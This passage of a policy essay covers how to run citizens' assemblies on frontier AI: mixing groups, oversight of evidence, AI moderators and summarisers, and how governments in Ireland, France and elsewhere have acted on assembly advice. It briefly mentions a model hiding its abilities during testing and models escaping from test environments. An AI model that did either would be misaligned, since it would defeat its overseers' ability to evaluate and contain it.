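3. Other witnesses explain what each option would achieve, what it would cost and who would pay.
4. Small groups draft recommendations and comment on each other's drafts.
5. The whole assembly amends the text and votes.

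America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters, is a good model for the briefing paper. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers set out the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each of 47 proposals. A nonpartisan advisory committee and experts with opposing views checked the text. Participants then met in groups of about 13, and each group agreed on questions to put to a panel of competing experts. This kept the most confident individuals from asking all the questions. Groups could also send queries to neutral fact-checkers, who replied during the event.

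Fishkin and colleagues say that in earlier deliberative polls, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' juries that seems to conflict with this, because jurors' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion. Both findings can be true, since jurors read knowing they will have to defend their views to other people. The timetable should therefore leave time for both quiet reading and discussion, even if sending out the briefing paper and going straight to a vote would save money.

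In the small groups, a facilitator makes sure that everyone speaks, raises any argument from the briefing that the group has missed, and keeps their own opinion private. More than 90% of participants in America in One Room strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

Organisers should also deliberately mix views within each group. Suppose 13 of an assembly's 100 members think slowing AI would be bad, matching the share in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. If organisers form ten groups of ten at random, each group has about a 23% chance of containing none of the 13, so about two groups would never hear that view from a member. Organisers can use the first survey to put at least one of the 13 in every group without telling anyone why.

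The person drafting a recommendation can change it without anyone noticing. Members should therefore write the text themselves, and staff who tidy it should show every change on a screen. Members should state in each recommendation who should do what, why, and what the best argument against it is. A lawyer can check that the legislature could enact the recommendation, as long as the members hear the advice and decide whether to follow it.

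### Counting votes and recording dissent

An assembly could adopt only recommendations that win a large majority, such as 75%. This encourages members to find wording that more of them can accept, but it also makes it harder to recommend changing current law. If 61 of 100 members want companies to get a regulator's permission before training a more capable model, a 75% rule leaves the assembly with no recommendation, and companies continue to decide for themselves. An assembly that only gives advice doesn't need such a high threshold. It can publish the vote count for every proposal and reserve a label such as "strong recommendation" for those that reach 75%.

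Members should rank the options instead of choosing one. In the invented vote on the sample mandate, outside evaluation got 48 votes and set capability levels got 44. If the four supporters of present law prefer evaluation to set levels, and the four supporters of a halt prefer set levels to evaluation, evaluation wins head-to-head by only 52 to 48. A legislature would then know that the assembly was almost evenly split on how strict the checks should be.

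The ballot should be secret, because members who have spent five weekends together may not want to disappoint each other. Any ten members who disagree with a recommendation should be able to write two pages of reasons, with the same staff help as the majority. The organisers should print these pages next to the recommendation, since few legislators will look for them in an appendix.

### Who chooses the evidence

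Experts or companies can capture an assembly by deciding which facts its members hear. The main protection is an oversight group that approves the briefing paper and the list of witnesses. Nine people would be enough. Two could favour frontier training under present law, two could favour it under outside checks, and two could want it to stop. The other three should have no public position on AI, and might be a retired judge, a statistician and someone who has run assemblies on other subjects. Because the group could still outvote any pair, any two of its members should be able to add their own page to the briefing.

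Assembly members also need the right to call witnesses. If any ten of them ask for someone, the organisers should have to invite that person or explain in writing why they won't. Under this rule, members of Belgium's panel could have challenged the organisers' late change of experts.

Witnesses should disclose any jobs, shares, grants, consulting fees and advisory posts from the past five years that relate to AI, and the organisers should print the list beside each witness's name. The rule has to cover campaigners against AI as well as company staff, because campaigners may depend on donors who expect a particular message.

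### Experts who disagree about the danger

Equal time for each side is fair when witnesses disagree about values, but when they disagree about facts, it can make a fringe view seem to be held by half the field. Giving each view time in proportion to its support among AI researchers also has a flaw, since most of them don't study catastrophic risk and may have given it little thought.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest. Briefings should show members how many researchers gave each answer, since the median alone would hide that minority and the mean alone would make the typical researcher seem three times as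 worried as they were.

It would also help if two opposing witnesses wrote a page together before the hearing, setting out what they agree on, the main factual claim that divides them, and what evidence would change each one's mind. They might find, for example, that they mostly disagree about whether a company would notice a model hiding its abilities during a test. Members could then make their recommendations conditional on the answer.

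### Company evidence and dangerous details

An assembly that excluded AI companies would be badly informed about unreleased models. But the companies should answer written questions from the members instead of giving presentations. A company engineer should appear alongside an outside evaluator who has tested the same model. If a company won't answer a question, the final report should include the question and the refusal.

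Some facts are unsafe to publish, such as the details of a weakness in a test environment or how a model could help someone make a pathogen. Members rarely need these facts. They don't have to know how to make a pathogen to decide whether a company should sell a model that helps people make one. The opposing sides of the oversight group could each choose a reviewer with security clearance to read the withheld material. The two reviewers would publish a short statement of what the material supports, how sure they are and what kind of detail they left out. Members would have to trust the reviewers, so they shouldn't base a recommendation on withheld evidence alone.

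### Facts that change between weekends

Members would have learned of a cyberattack on Britain's pensions department and of Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model between sessions in mid-November and mid-December 2026. Either event could easily have changed a vote. Every factual claim in the briefing should therefore carry a date, and each weekend should open with a bulletin of corrections that the oversight group has approved.

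On the last day, members should list the few facts their recommendations most depend on. If the national testing body reports before the legislature responds that one of these facts no longer holds, the organisers should recall the members for a day to reconsider the recommendations that relied on it. The testing body should trigger this recall, because a legislature with that power could ask the members to vote again whenever it disliked the result.

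| Safeguard | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Oversight group | One side resigns, or the group settles nearly every disputed passage in the same side's favour |
| Right to call witnesses | Organisers refuse most requests for one kind of witness, or members don't know they have the right |
| Disclosure of interests | Members learn about a witness's ties from the press |
| Statement on withheld evidence | The two reviewers can't agree on a text, or a company withholds facts that are embarrassing but harmless |
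| Dated evidence | Drafts repeat a claim that a bulletin has corrected |
| Recall session | Somebody calls one without naming a fact that has changed |

Several groups copying the same phrase from one witness's handout is another warning sign of capture. The explanation may be innocent. For example, that witness may have spoken more clearly than the others. A facilitator can check by asking members to explain the point in their own words and give the best objection to it.

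### America in One Room and group polarisation

America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions before and after, but got no briefing and held no organised discussions. At the start, Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals. The parties moved closer together on 22 of these, while opinion in the control group changed very little.

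Some of the changes were large. The share of Republicans who wanted to reduce the number of refugees settling in the United States fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who opposed a reduction rose from 58% to 75%. On a scale of 0 to 10, the gap between the parties' averages shrank from 3.75 to 2.33. Both parties moved in the same direction, so people can converge without all becoming more moderate. Discussion didn't bring the parties together on every issue. On a Green New Deal, the gap went from 4.59 to 4.98, a change small enough to be due to chance.

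PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that participants eventually returned to their old views, although they were more likely to engage in civil society in the long run. An assembly's organisers should repeat the survey six months later, so that the legislature knows whether the members still support their recommendations.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, had given good reasons to expect the opposite result. He argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, because members mostly hear arguments for the side most favour and adjust their opinions to fit in. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the idea on 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global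 warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

Similarly, juries tend to award far more in punitive damages than the median juror wanted before the discussion, according to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*. If nearly everyone in a group starts out afraid of AI, discussion could easily leave them more afraid, whatever the evidence.

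Sunstein (2000) accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise, and attributed this to the setting, in which organisers present materials on each issue. Fishkin and colleagues also credit mixed groups, trained moderators and confidential questionnaires. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) found that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike after like-minded people talked, so confidentiality can't be enough on its own. America in One Room used all these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed. An assembly should therefore use them all, particularly mixed groups and balanced evidence.

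### Whether discussion calms fear of AI

The Belgian and Swiss panels on AI left their members more favourable to AI on average. An event at Harvard University in March 2026 had the opposite effect. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on the danger of extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

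Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered surveys both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose between broad ranges, so a modest shift in their answers could move the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

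After an event of about an hour, newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most.

The study is weak evidence about the public. It had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares co-wrote the paper about his own event. But most members of an assembly will also be newcomers, so the first persuasive speaker they hear may have a large effect. Opposing witnesses should speak in the same session. The organisers could also have half the members hear one side first and half the other, then compare the two groups' answers.

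There is no good reason to expect discussion to either lower or raise fear of AI. The effect probably depends on what people hear. Belgium's panel opened with demonstrations of AI's uses, while the Harvard event opened with the case that AI could kill everyone. Thinking AI is risky is also different from feeling anxious about it. Someone could become more convinced of the danger and still feel calmer because they now know what they want the government to do.

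Discussion may well make fear more specific, but there is little direct evidence on this. The Harvard survey measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, not how they thought it would happen. An assembly could find out by asking its members, before and after the discussion, what they fear, who could prevent it and how. If a member first writes "AI will take over" and later writes "companies test models in places the models can escape from", her fear has become more specific, whether or not it has become weaker. A legislature can also do much more about the second fear.

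### AI as a moderator

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens' Assemblies*, McKinney lists eleven ways to use AI in an assembly and urges organisers to be cautious. One of the simplest is to have AI run an online meeting. democracy.community describes a Stanford tool that limits each speaker to 45 seconds, prompts quiet people to talk and can intervene when someone is uncivil. Members can see these rules and complain about them, so the tool has little chance to influence opinions unnoticed.

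Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that prepares people for a discussion. They divided 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups had better discussions, with 61.8% of them scoring above the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Participants' opinions shifted by about the same total amount in all three conditions, which is some evidence that the chatbot didn't steer them.

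However, most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the same Google model that talked to participants also scored the discussions. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages. The result is promising enough for an assembly to try the method, as long as independent people score the discussions.

A conversation with a chatbot can't replace the other members. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), an experiment with 4,088 Americans, compared chatbot conversations about policy with earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. The chats tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls. But opinions spread out slightly after the chats, whereas people in the polls had moved closer together. The change in spread was not significantly different from that in a control group that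 chatted about travel, so chatbots may not divide people, but they don't seem to bring them together.

### AI as a summariser

The best-known AI summariser is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in the journal *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
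2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for instance 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as if they were votes, and shows the group the winner or a few of the top drafts.
5. Members criticise the statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms included.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's, and groups were less divided afterwards. The AI took seconds, whereas human mediators took several minutes. Its first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

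*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the objection that people who build a system to maximise agreement misunderstand what discussion is for. On frontier AI, the practical danger is that such a system would favour vague statements. Suppose two of five members want government testing, two want training to stop at set capability levels, and one wants companies to "develop AI responsibly". If the first four all put that phrase second, it beats each of the other proposals by three votes to two, although only one member ranked it first and it is too vague for a legislature to act on. An assembly that used such a system should accept only statements that choose between the options in its mandate.

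AI summaries can also lose unusual views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern one immigrant neighbourhood. A summariser might drop those 200 or fold them into a general category such as "community impact". Weinberg would bar any tool from public deliberation unless independent tests show that it protects dissenting and rare contributions about as well as human summarisers. An assembly of 100 people can mostly avoid the problem, because staff can read everything the members write. Staff would need an AI summariser only if the wider public sent in thousands of comments.

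The models' values are also a problem, because summarising requires judging which points matter. Landemore reports that The Economist compared models with survey respondents and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests that several models could debate a summary and leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. But a few laboratories with a stake in the result would still control all the models.

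Using AI in an assembly might put off the people it most needs to hear from, even if the tool is neutral. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment in which respondents read about tasks, such as summarising or moderating, that researchers had randomly assigned to a human or an AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, which reviews this research, reports that people were less willing to take part when AI did the work, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An assembly on frontier AI should therefore say in its invitation that people will run the discussions and write the report. It can still use AI for captions or translation if members agree. If it also uses AI to sort public comments, staff should summarise a random sample of them by hand and publish both versions.

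## Turning recommendations into decisions

Once an assembly's members have voted on their report, somebody else nearly always has to decide what to do with it. There are four common arrangements:

- Advice only: the authority receives the report and owes the members nothing further, as with the Swiss assembly on AI.
- A duty to reply: the authority must answer each recommendation by a set date and give reasons for any it rejects.
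- A draft bill: the members' proposal goes to a legislature as a text on which it must vote.
- A referendum: the whole electorate accepts or rejects the proposal.

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites two counts of how often authorities follow citizens' advice. Of 55 mini-publics studied by the OECD, about four in ten had all their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some and one in ten had none. In a Spanish study of 39 cases of citizen participation, authorities implemented the recommendations fully in one in ten cases, partly in eight in ten and not at all in one in ten.

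These counts weight every recommendation equally, so a government that adopts ten easy proposals and rejects the only important one would score 91%. They also don't show whether a government followed the advice or had already planned to do the same thing.

### Ireland's path to the abortion referendum

From 1983 the Irish constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and only a referendum could change that. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair, with abortion as its first subject. Critics called it a way to put off a difficult decision.

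In April 2017, 87% of the members voted against keeping the constitutional article in full, The Journal reports. spunout's *Major reforms proposed to Ireland’s abortion laws* reports that they preferred replacing the article to deleting it. 64% supported access to abortion on request (The University Times' *Citizens’ Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access*, 2017).

The report then went to a parliamentary committee set up solely to consider it. Oireachtas' *Committee receives Citizens' Assembly recommendations* (July 2017) says the committee would engage with each recommendation and hold public hearings after the summer. The committee accepted the assembly's main conclusion by 15 votes to 3, with two abstentions, as The Irish Times' *Eighth Amendment committee accepts Citizens' Assembly vote* reports. But it didn't accept every recommendation. In its report that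 December, it recommended deleting the article outright and allowing abortion without restriction in the first 12 weeks, according to the civil liberties group ICCL.

The text the government finally put to voters was closer to the assembly's idea, because it replaced the old article with a sentence that let parliament regulate abortion. On 25 May 2018, thirteen months after the assembly's vote, 66.4% voted yes. Parliament passed the new abortion law before the end of the year.

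The similar results in the assembly (64%) and the referendum (66.4%) don't prove that a small group can predict a national vote. The two groups answered different questions, and a random sample of 99 has a margin of error of about 10 points. Irish opinion had also been changing for years, so the referendum might have passed without any assembly. It is easier to believe that the assembly affected politicians, because the committee had to say publicly whether it agreed with each recommendation made by a group of ordinary voters.

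The assembly did not persuade the losing side. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reports that the Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had given up even the pretence of balance. But opponents of abortion could still argue their case before the committee and to every voter in the country before the members' recommendations could become law. Cristina Lafont worries about cases where people don't get that chance.

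### Two defeats in March 2024

Ireland followed a similar path on gender equality and got the opposite result. Another assembly of 99 citizens sent parliament 45 recommendations in June 2021, and a committee endorsed them in December 2022. In referendums on 8 March 2024, 33 months after the assembly reported, 67.7% of voters rejected an amendment on the family and 73.9% rejected one on care.

The government changed the assembly's wording before the vote. The assembly wanted to replace an old passage about women's duties in the home with a gender-neutral text that would oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. Under the government's version, the state would only "strive" to support care within families. Some disability campaigners who wanted stronger support for care therefore opposed the amendment. People who preferred the existing article also opposed it. The result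 doesn't show how the assembly's version would have done.

*No in referendums on gender equality*, from Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, gives other explanations from the political scientist Jane Suiter. The assembly met online because of the pandemic and got little attention, and the government chose the referendum date in a hurry. The delay may have made the lack of attention worse, since few voters will remember an assembly that reported almost three years earlier.

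A government may have good reasons to change an assembly's text, for instance if lawyers expect a phrase to cause prolonged litigation. It should then publish both versions side by side and call the members back for a day to say whether the new one still does what they intended. In 2024, that would have given voters useful information before the campaign began.

### France's climate convention and the promise of "no filter"

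President Emmanuel Macron created France's climate convention after the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") protests, which began over fuel taxes. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who were among the researchers allowed to observe the convention, write in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022) that it cost €6.7 million. The 150 members agreed on 149 proposals in June 2020, and 95% of valid votes supported the report as a whole (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2021).

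Macron promised in 2019 that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In a text addressed to their fellow citizens, the members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat defined "without filter" as passing the proposals on without rewording or adapting them. But Macron rejected three when they arrived: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that he was committed to carrying out all the others.

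Ministers then negotiated over the 146 with businesses, lobbyists and the members themselves. People who counted what survived got very different results.

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in changed form | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | 15 proposals, about 10% | Not counted as a success | Not given |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

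*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) counted executive measures and the climate bill as the government had proposed it, two months before the bill became law. *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies?*, which Bourdeaud and Ollivier wrote as activists for democratic renewal, includes only the proposals they consider effectively implemented. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) looked back after several years, when slower measures had had time to appear. The network that published this last study promotes climate assemblies, so it had some interest in a good result, and the activists likewise had an interest in showing a broken promise.

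The largest disagreement is about proposals that the government changed. Uptake by 2025 was 71% if they count as successes and 20% if they don't. Neither way of counting suits every proposal. The members wanted to make ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, a serious crime, and the government turned it into a lesser offence. By December 2020, Réseau Action Climat, a network of climate campaigners, had objected to the government's own scorecard. The network judged that about 30 of the 51 measures the government listed as partly or fully implemented fell short of what members had asked for, according to CDURABLE.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). It would be better to let the members judge each changed proposal, because they know what it was for.

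The assembly's members had one chance to judge the government's response, in February 2021, and gave it 3 out of 10. A source at the ecology ministry told Natura Sciences that this was no surprise, and that the government had openly acknowledged its disagreement on measures such as ecocide. That is a reasonable defence of those refusals, but a poor one of Macron's original promise, since a president who intends to disagree openly shouldn't promise to leave everything unfiltered. He also couldn't have guaranteed that parliament would pass 146 measures unchanged, but he could have promised to respond to each one by a set date and give a reason for the decision.

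Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed proposals. They also found that several proposals were new to the political debate, so the convention did more than repeat existing plans.

No referendum followed. The members chose not to ask for one on most of their proposals, and Macron dropped the one referendum he had accepted, on adding biodiversity to the constitution. Courant says studies show the French would have approved almost all the proposals. Yet Giraudet and colleagues, who include Courant, conclude that the convention failed to win significant support among the wider public. People may like a proposal in a poll and still feel no attachment to the group that wrote it. A referendum would have forced the members to explain their work to the public.

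### Permanent bodies in Ostbelgien and Paris

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has about 80,000 people and its own parliament. In 2019 that parliament created a permanent council of 24 citizens. The council chooses subjects and convenes a separate assembly for each, usually of 25 to 50 people. Residents can also start the process, as Swissinfo notes.

Ostbelgien's follow-up procedure is the useful part for other governments. The members present their recommendations in public to the parliamentary committee and the minister responsible for the subject. The politicians must say which recommendations they will implement and how, and justify any refusal. Within about a year, they meet the members again to report on progress. The parliament is not obliged to agree. The procedure is also easier in a region small enough that a minister may run into a member in daily life, and Ostbelgien's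 parliament has limited powers.

In 2021, Paris gave a permanent assembly of 100 residents a way to put proposals on the city council's agenda. Members can draft a "citizen bill" with help from city staff, and the council adopted the first one, on homelessness, in July 2024. Councillors have to vote on a bill's specific wording, whereas they could welcome a general recommendation and not act on it. But a bill takes longer to write, and members depend more on the staff who know how to draft it.

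Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens' assembly that is here to stay*, on a new permanent assembly in South Korea, argues that a permanent assembly is harder to ignore because it meets again. Ministers have to expect a new group of citizens to ask what became of the last report. A study for the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) suggests that a permanent assembly there should receive reasoned replies and have citizen follow-up committees from the outset.

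Scheduled public reports can provide some of the same benefit without a permanent body. After its first citizens' assembly, Vilnius scheduled two public reports on implementation in 2026, according to DemocracyNext's *Notes from Vilnius’ first citizens’ assembly* (2026). By contrast, the German parliament's assembly on nutrition reported in February 2024, and two years later none of its recommendations had become policy (Bürgerrat's *‘I googled it first’*, 2026). Germany had elected a new parliament in the meantime, and its members, who had not commissioned the report, may have felt no duty to respond to it.

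### Oregon's panels that advise voters

Oregon's panels, called Citizens' Initiative Reviews, send their advice to voters instead of politicians. About two dozen randomly chosen voters spend several days examining a measure already on the ballot. They question both campaigns and write a page of key findings, with the best arguments for and against. The state prints this page in the pamphlet it mails to voters before the election.

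Voters are free to disagree with the panel. In 2010, 21 of 24 panel members opposed a measure for longer minimum prison sentences, but it passed with about 57% of the vote. The panel did not fail if the people who read its page understood the measure better, though many voters never open the pamphlet.

A panel like this would have suited the data-centre ballots. In Ottawa, Kansas, a panel could have written a page like Oregon's, explaining to residents who mainly feared frontier AI that the power cap wouldn't stop a training run elsewhere, so they needed to press somebody else as well.

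### Whether people who took no part accept the result

Almost everyone affected by an assembly's recommendations will have had no part in making them, and many will dislike them. Two experiments tested how such people react, but their findings differ on what happens when a government ignores the recommendations.

Van Dijk and Lefevere gave 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, an invented newspaper article about how to spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly chosen citizens had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without them. Respondents then rated the decision on seven-point scales.

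When the government adopted both measures, people rated the process 0.64 points fairer than when it had not consulted citizens, and their willingness to accept the decision was 0.45 points higher. When it adopted neither, fairness was 0.64 points lower than without consultation, and acceptance was 0.53 points lower. Adopting only one also seemed to leave people slightly less satisfied than not consulting citizens at all. This last result is tentative but worrying, because partial adoption is the most common outcome in practice.

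*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports a harder test in Ireland. The researchers asked 1,309 people whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then told each person that the decision was the opposite of what they wanted. In some versions, a citizens' assembly had recommended that decision. In others, the assembly had agreed with the respondent, but its recommendation was not followed. The table gives average scores from 0 to 10, calculated from the study's regression results.

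| | No assembly | Assembly recommended the decision | Assembly recommended the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, parliament decided | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Fairness, referendum decided | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Acceptance, parliament decided | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Acceptance, referendum decided | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

People on the losing side of a decision were more willing to accept it if an assembly had recommended it. If parliament had overruled the assembly, they were about as willing to accept the decision as if there had been no assembly. A referendum increased acceptance more than an assembly did. The gains came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, who are the people an assembly on frontier AI most needs to reach.

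The studies may disagree about overruled assemblies because Ireland has held several well-known assemblies, and voters there have seen politicians reject some recommendations without the system failing. People in the Irish study who sided with the overruled assembly may also have felt heard because a group of citizens had agreed with them. Both studies used invented decisions, and neither subject frightens people as frontier AI does. It would be prudent to assume that ignoring an assembly brings little benefit and may do damage.

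Neither experiment tested whether people accept a refusal more easily when it is explained, and Van Dijk and Lefevere recommend that others study this. For now, the argument for publishing reasons is that people can use them to check and dispute the decision, whether or not the reasons make anyone more satisfied with it.

### A timetable for frontier AI

The Irish abortion process took 13 months from the assembly's vote to the referendum. If an assembly on frontier AI had voted on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the same timetable would have produced a referendum in August 2027. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training within seven weeks of that disclosure, so a legislature needs a faster way to answer. The sample mandate gives it eight weeks, which it could use as follows:

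1. When it convenes the assembly, the legislature names one minister and one committee to receive the report. The duty belongs to the office, so a reshuffle doesn't cancel it.
2. In the first week after the report, the committee publishes it in full and questions members from the majority and the minority in public.
3. By the fourth week, the minister answers every recommendation in writing. The answer is to accept it, accept it with stated changes or refuse it, and each acceptance comes with a responsible official and a date.
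4. By the eighth week, the committee says where it disagrees with the minister, and the legislature votes on its reply.
5. After six months, the members return for a day to question the minister and judge whether any changed measures still do what they intended.

The organisers could run the six-month repeat survey during the same visit. If the minister misses the fourth-week deadline, the committee should put the unanswered recommendations to a vote of the legislature itself. Otherwise a minister who dislikes the report can put off replying indefinitely. The legislature should also avoid setting the reporting date just before an election, because the duty to reply may then fall on people who never agreed to it.

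A useful refusal gives a reason that people can check. Suppose the assembly wants a regulator to approve each step up in capability. The government could reply, "The national testing body can examine two models a year and this would require six, so we refuse for now and will decide again after the March budget." A company, a campaigner or a member of the assembly could dispute those figures, and everyone would know when to ask again. A reply such as "The government takes safety seriously and will keep this under review" gives them no figures to dispute and no date. If the reason is secret, the minister can at least say so and let the committee examine it in private.

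If a recommendation needs new law, the committee should ask parliament's lawyers to draft a bill and then hold a vote on it. France's experience suggests that detailed recommendations help, though assembly members should still leave technical limits to specialists.

A referendum is better kept for a decision meant to last, such as whether to create a permanent authority with power over all frontier training. The Irish experiment suggests that people on the losing side would accept such a decision more readily from voters than from parliament. An assembly could help write the question, and a second, smaller panel could explain it to voters, as in Oregon. The threshold for passing it also matters. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had designed, but the province required 60%, so the old system stayed.

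### Signs of delay and cover

A government that wants to avoid a decision can convene an assembly and say that it must wait for the result. The clearest sign of this is that a bill ready for a vote stalls once the assembly begins. Other signs are a mandate with no reporting date, or a second consultation on the same question before anyone has responded to the first. Motive alone is a bad guide. In 2016, Ireland's government may well have wanted to postpone a vote on abortion, but the committee and its public hearings made further delay difficult. Anyone judging the AI assembly that Irish parliamentarians have requested should therefore look for a named committee and a date before asking what ministers privately want.

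An assembly can also help justify a decision the government has already made, as may have happened with Belgium's panel on AI, which met after negotiators had settled the EU's AI Act. The minister can make this easy to check by publishing the government's plans before the assembly's first weekend. If every accepted recommendation was already in those plans and every refused one was new, the assembly has not changed policy, even if the official uptake figure is high. The government might still be right on each point, but it shouldn't claim that citizens wrote its policy.

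It is also suspicious if ministers praise the members but never mention their votes, or quote the assembly only on the proposals they like. Swissinfo quotes a researcher who criticises Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, for failing to act on its climate assembly, and who calls unused recommendations one of the biggest risks of citizen participation. Members can protect themselves a little by choosing a small group, before they disband, to track every recommendation in public. This group would need a small budget and access to the responsible officials. The legislature should promise both in the mandate, while it still wants the assembly to happen.

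## Legal limits on assemblies, votes and leaders

A court can strike down a law that fully adopts an assembly's recommendation. Public support, whether expressed through an assembly, a ballot or an election, doesn't give a government new legal powers.

### What the rule of law requires

The most practical guide is the Venice Commission's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025). The commission is a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. No court enforces the checklist directly, though the European Court of Human Rights has referred to the commission's earlier work on it. Several of its requirements matter for anyone who wants to control frontier AI:

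- Legal authority: officials may act only within powers that the law defines. If a legislature lets ministers write detailed rules, the statute must state the purpose and scope of those rules.
- Prior and general rules: people must be able to find out what the law requires before they act. The commission admits that this is hard when technology changes quickly, but it keeps the requirement.
- Rights: a majority can't simply vote them away, and a government that restricts them must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate.
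- Equal treatment: the same rules apply to everyone in the same position, so an official can't halt one company's work and ignore an identical risk at its rival.
- Court review: an independent judge can decide whether officials acted lawfully, and officials must obey the ruling.

The checklist also covers companies whose power resembles that of a state. The commission wants elected legislatures to regulate these companies and courts to supervise them. For AI providers, it asks for risk assessments and an independent oversight body with its own staff and money and the power to investigate. The American accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, falls well short of that. A government can therefore fail the test by relying on company promises to control frontier training, even if no official breaks a law.

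### What an assembly may lawfully do

The commission mentions consultative assemblies as one way to involve the public in drafting laws. A university or charity can usually hold one without special permission, but then no authority has to reply to the members. A public body needs legal power to convene an assembly and spend money on it, which Ireland provides through parliamentary resolutions.

The law also limits how organisers select members. EU data-protection law gives political opinions extra protection, and an answer about slowing AI probably counts as a political opinion. Organisers who use attitude quotas should therefore get each volunteer's explicit consent. US courts almost always reject racial quotas set by government, so a federal organiser would be safer using quotas for age, region, education and opinion, then checking how closely the members resemble the population in other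 ways.

An assembly normally can't bind anyone by itself. France's constitution voids any binding instruction to a member of parliament, so Emmanuel Macron's promise of "no filter" could not have obliged deputies to pass the climate convention's proposals. The US Constitution gives federal lawmaking to Congress and requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials who exercise significant authority. Frazier's proposed council could conflict with the appointment rule, because its choice of training constitutions would decide which companies could compete for some federal contracts. The simplest fix is to have an agency head accept or reject the council's choice and give reasons.

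The council would then be advisory, so the US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 could apply. The Act covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice. Such a group needs a charter, a fair balance of viewpoints, public notice of its meetings and records that the public can read. Meetings are open unless a legal exception applies, such as the one for classified material. A federal official must attend and may adjourn them.

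| Mini-public | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
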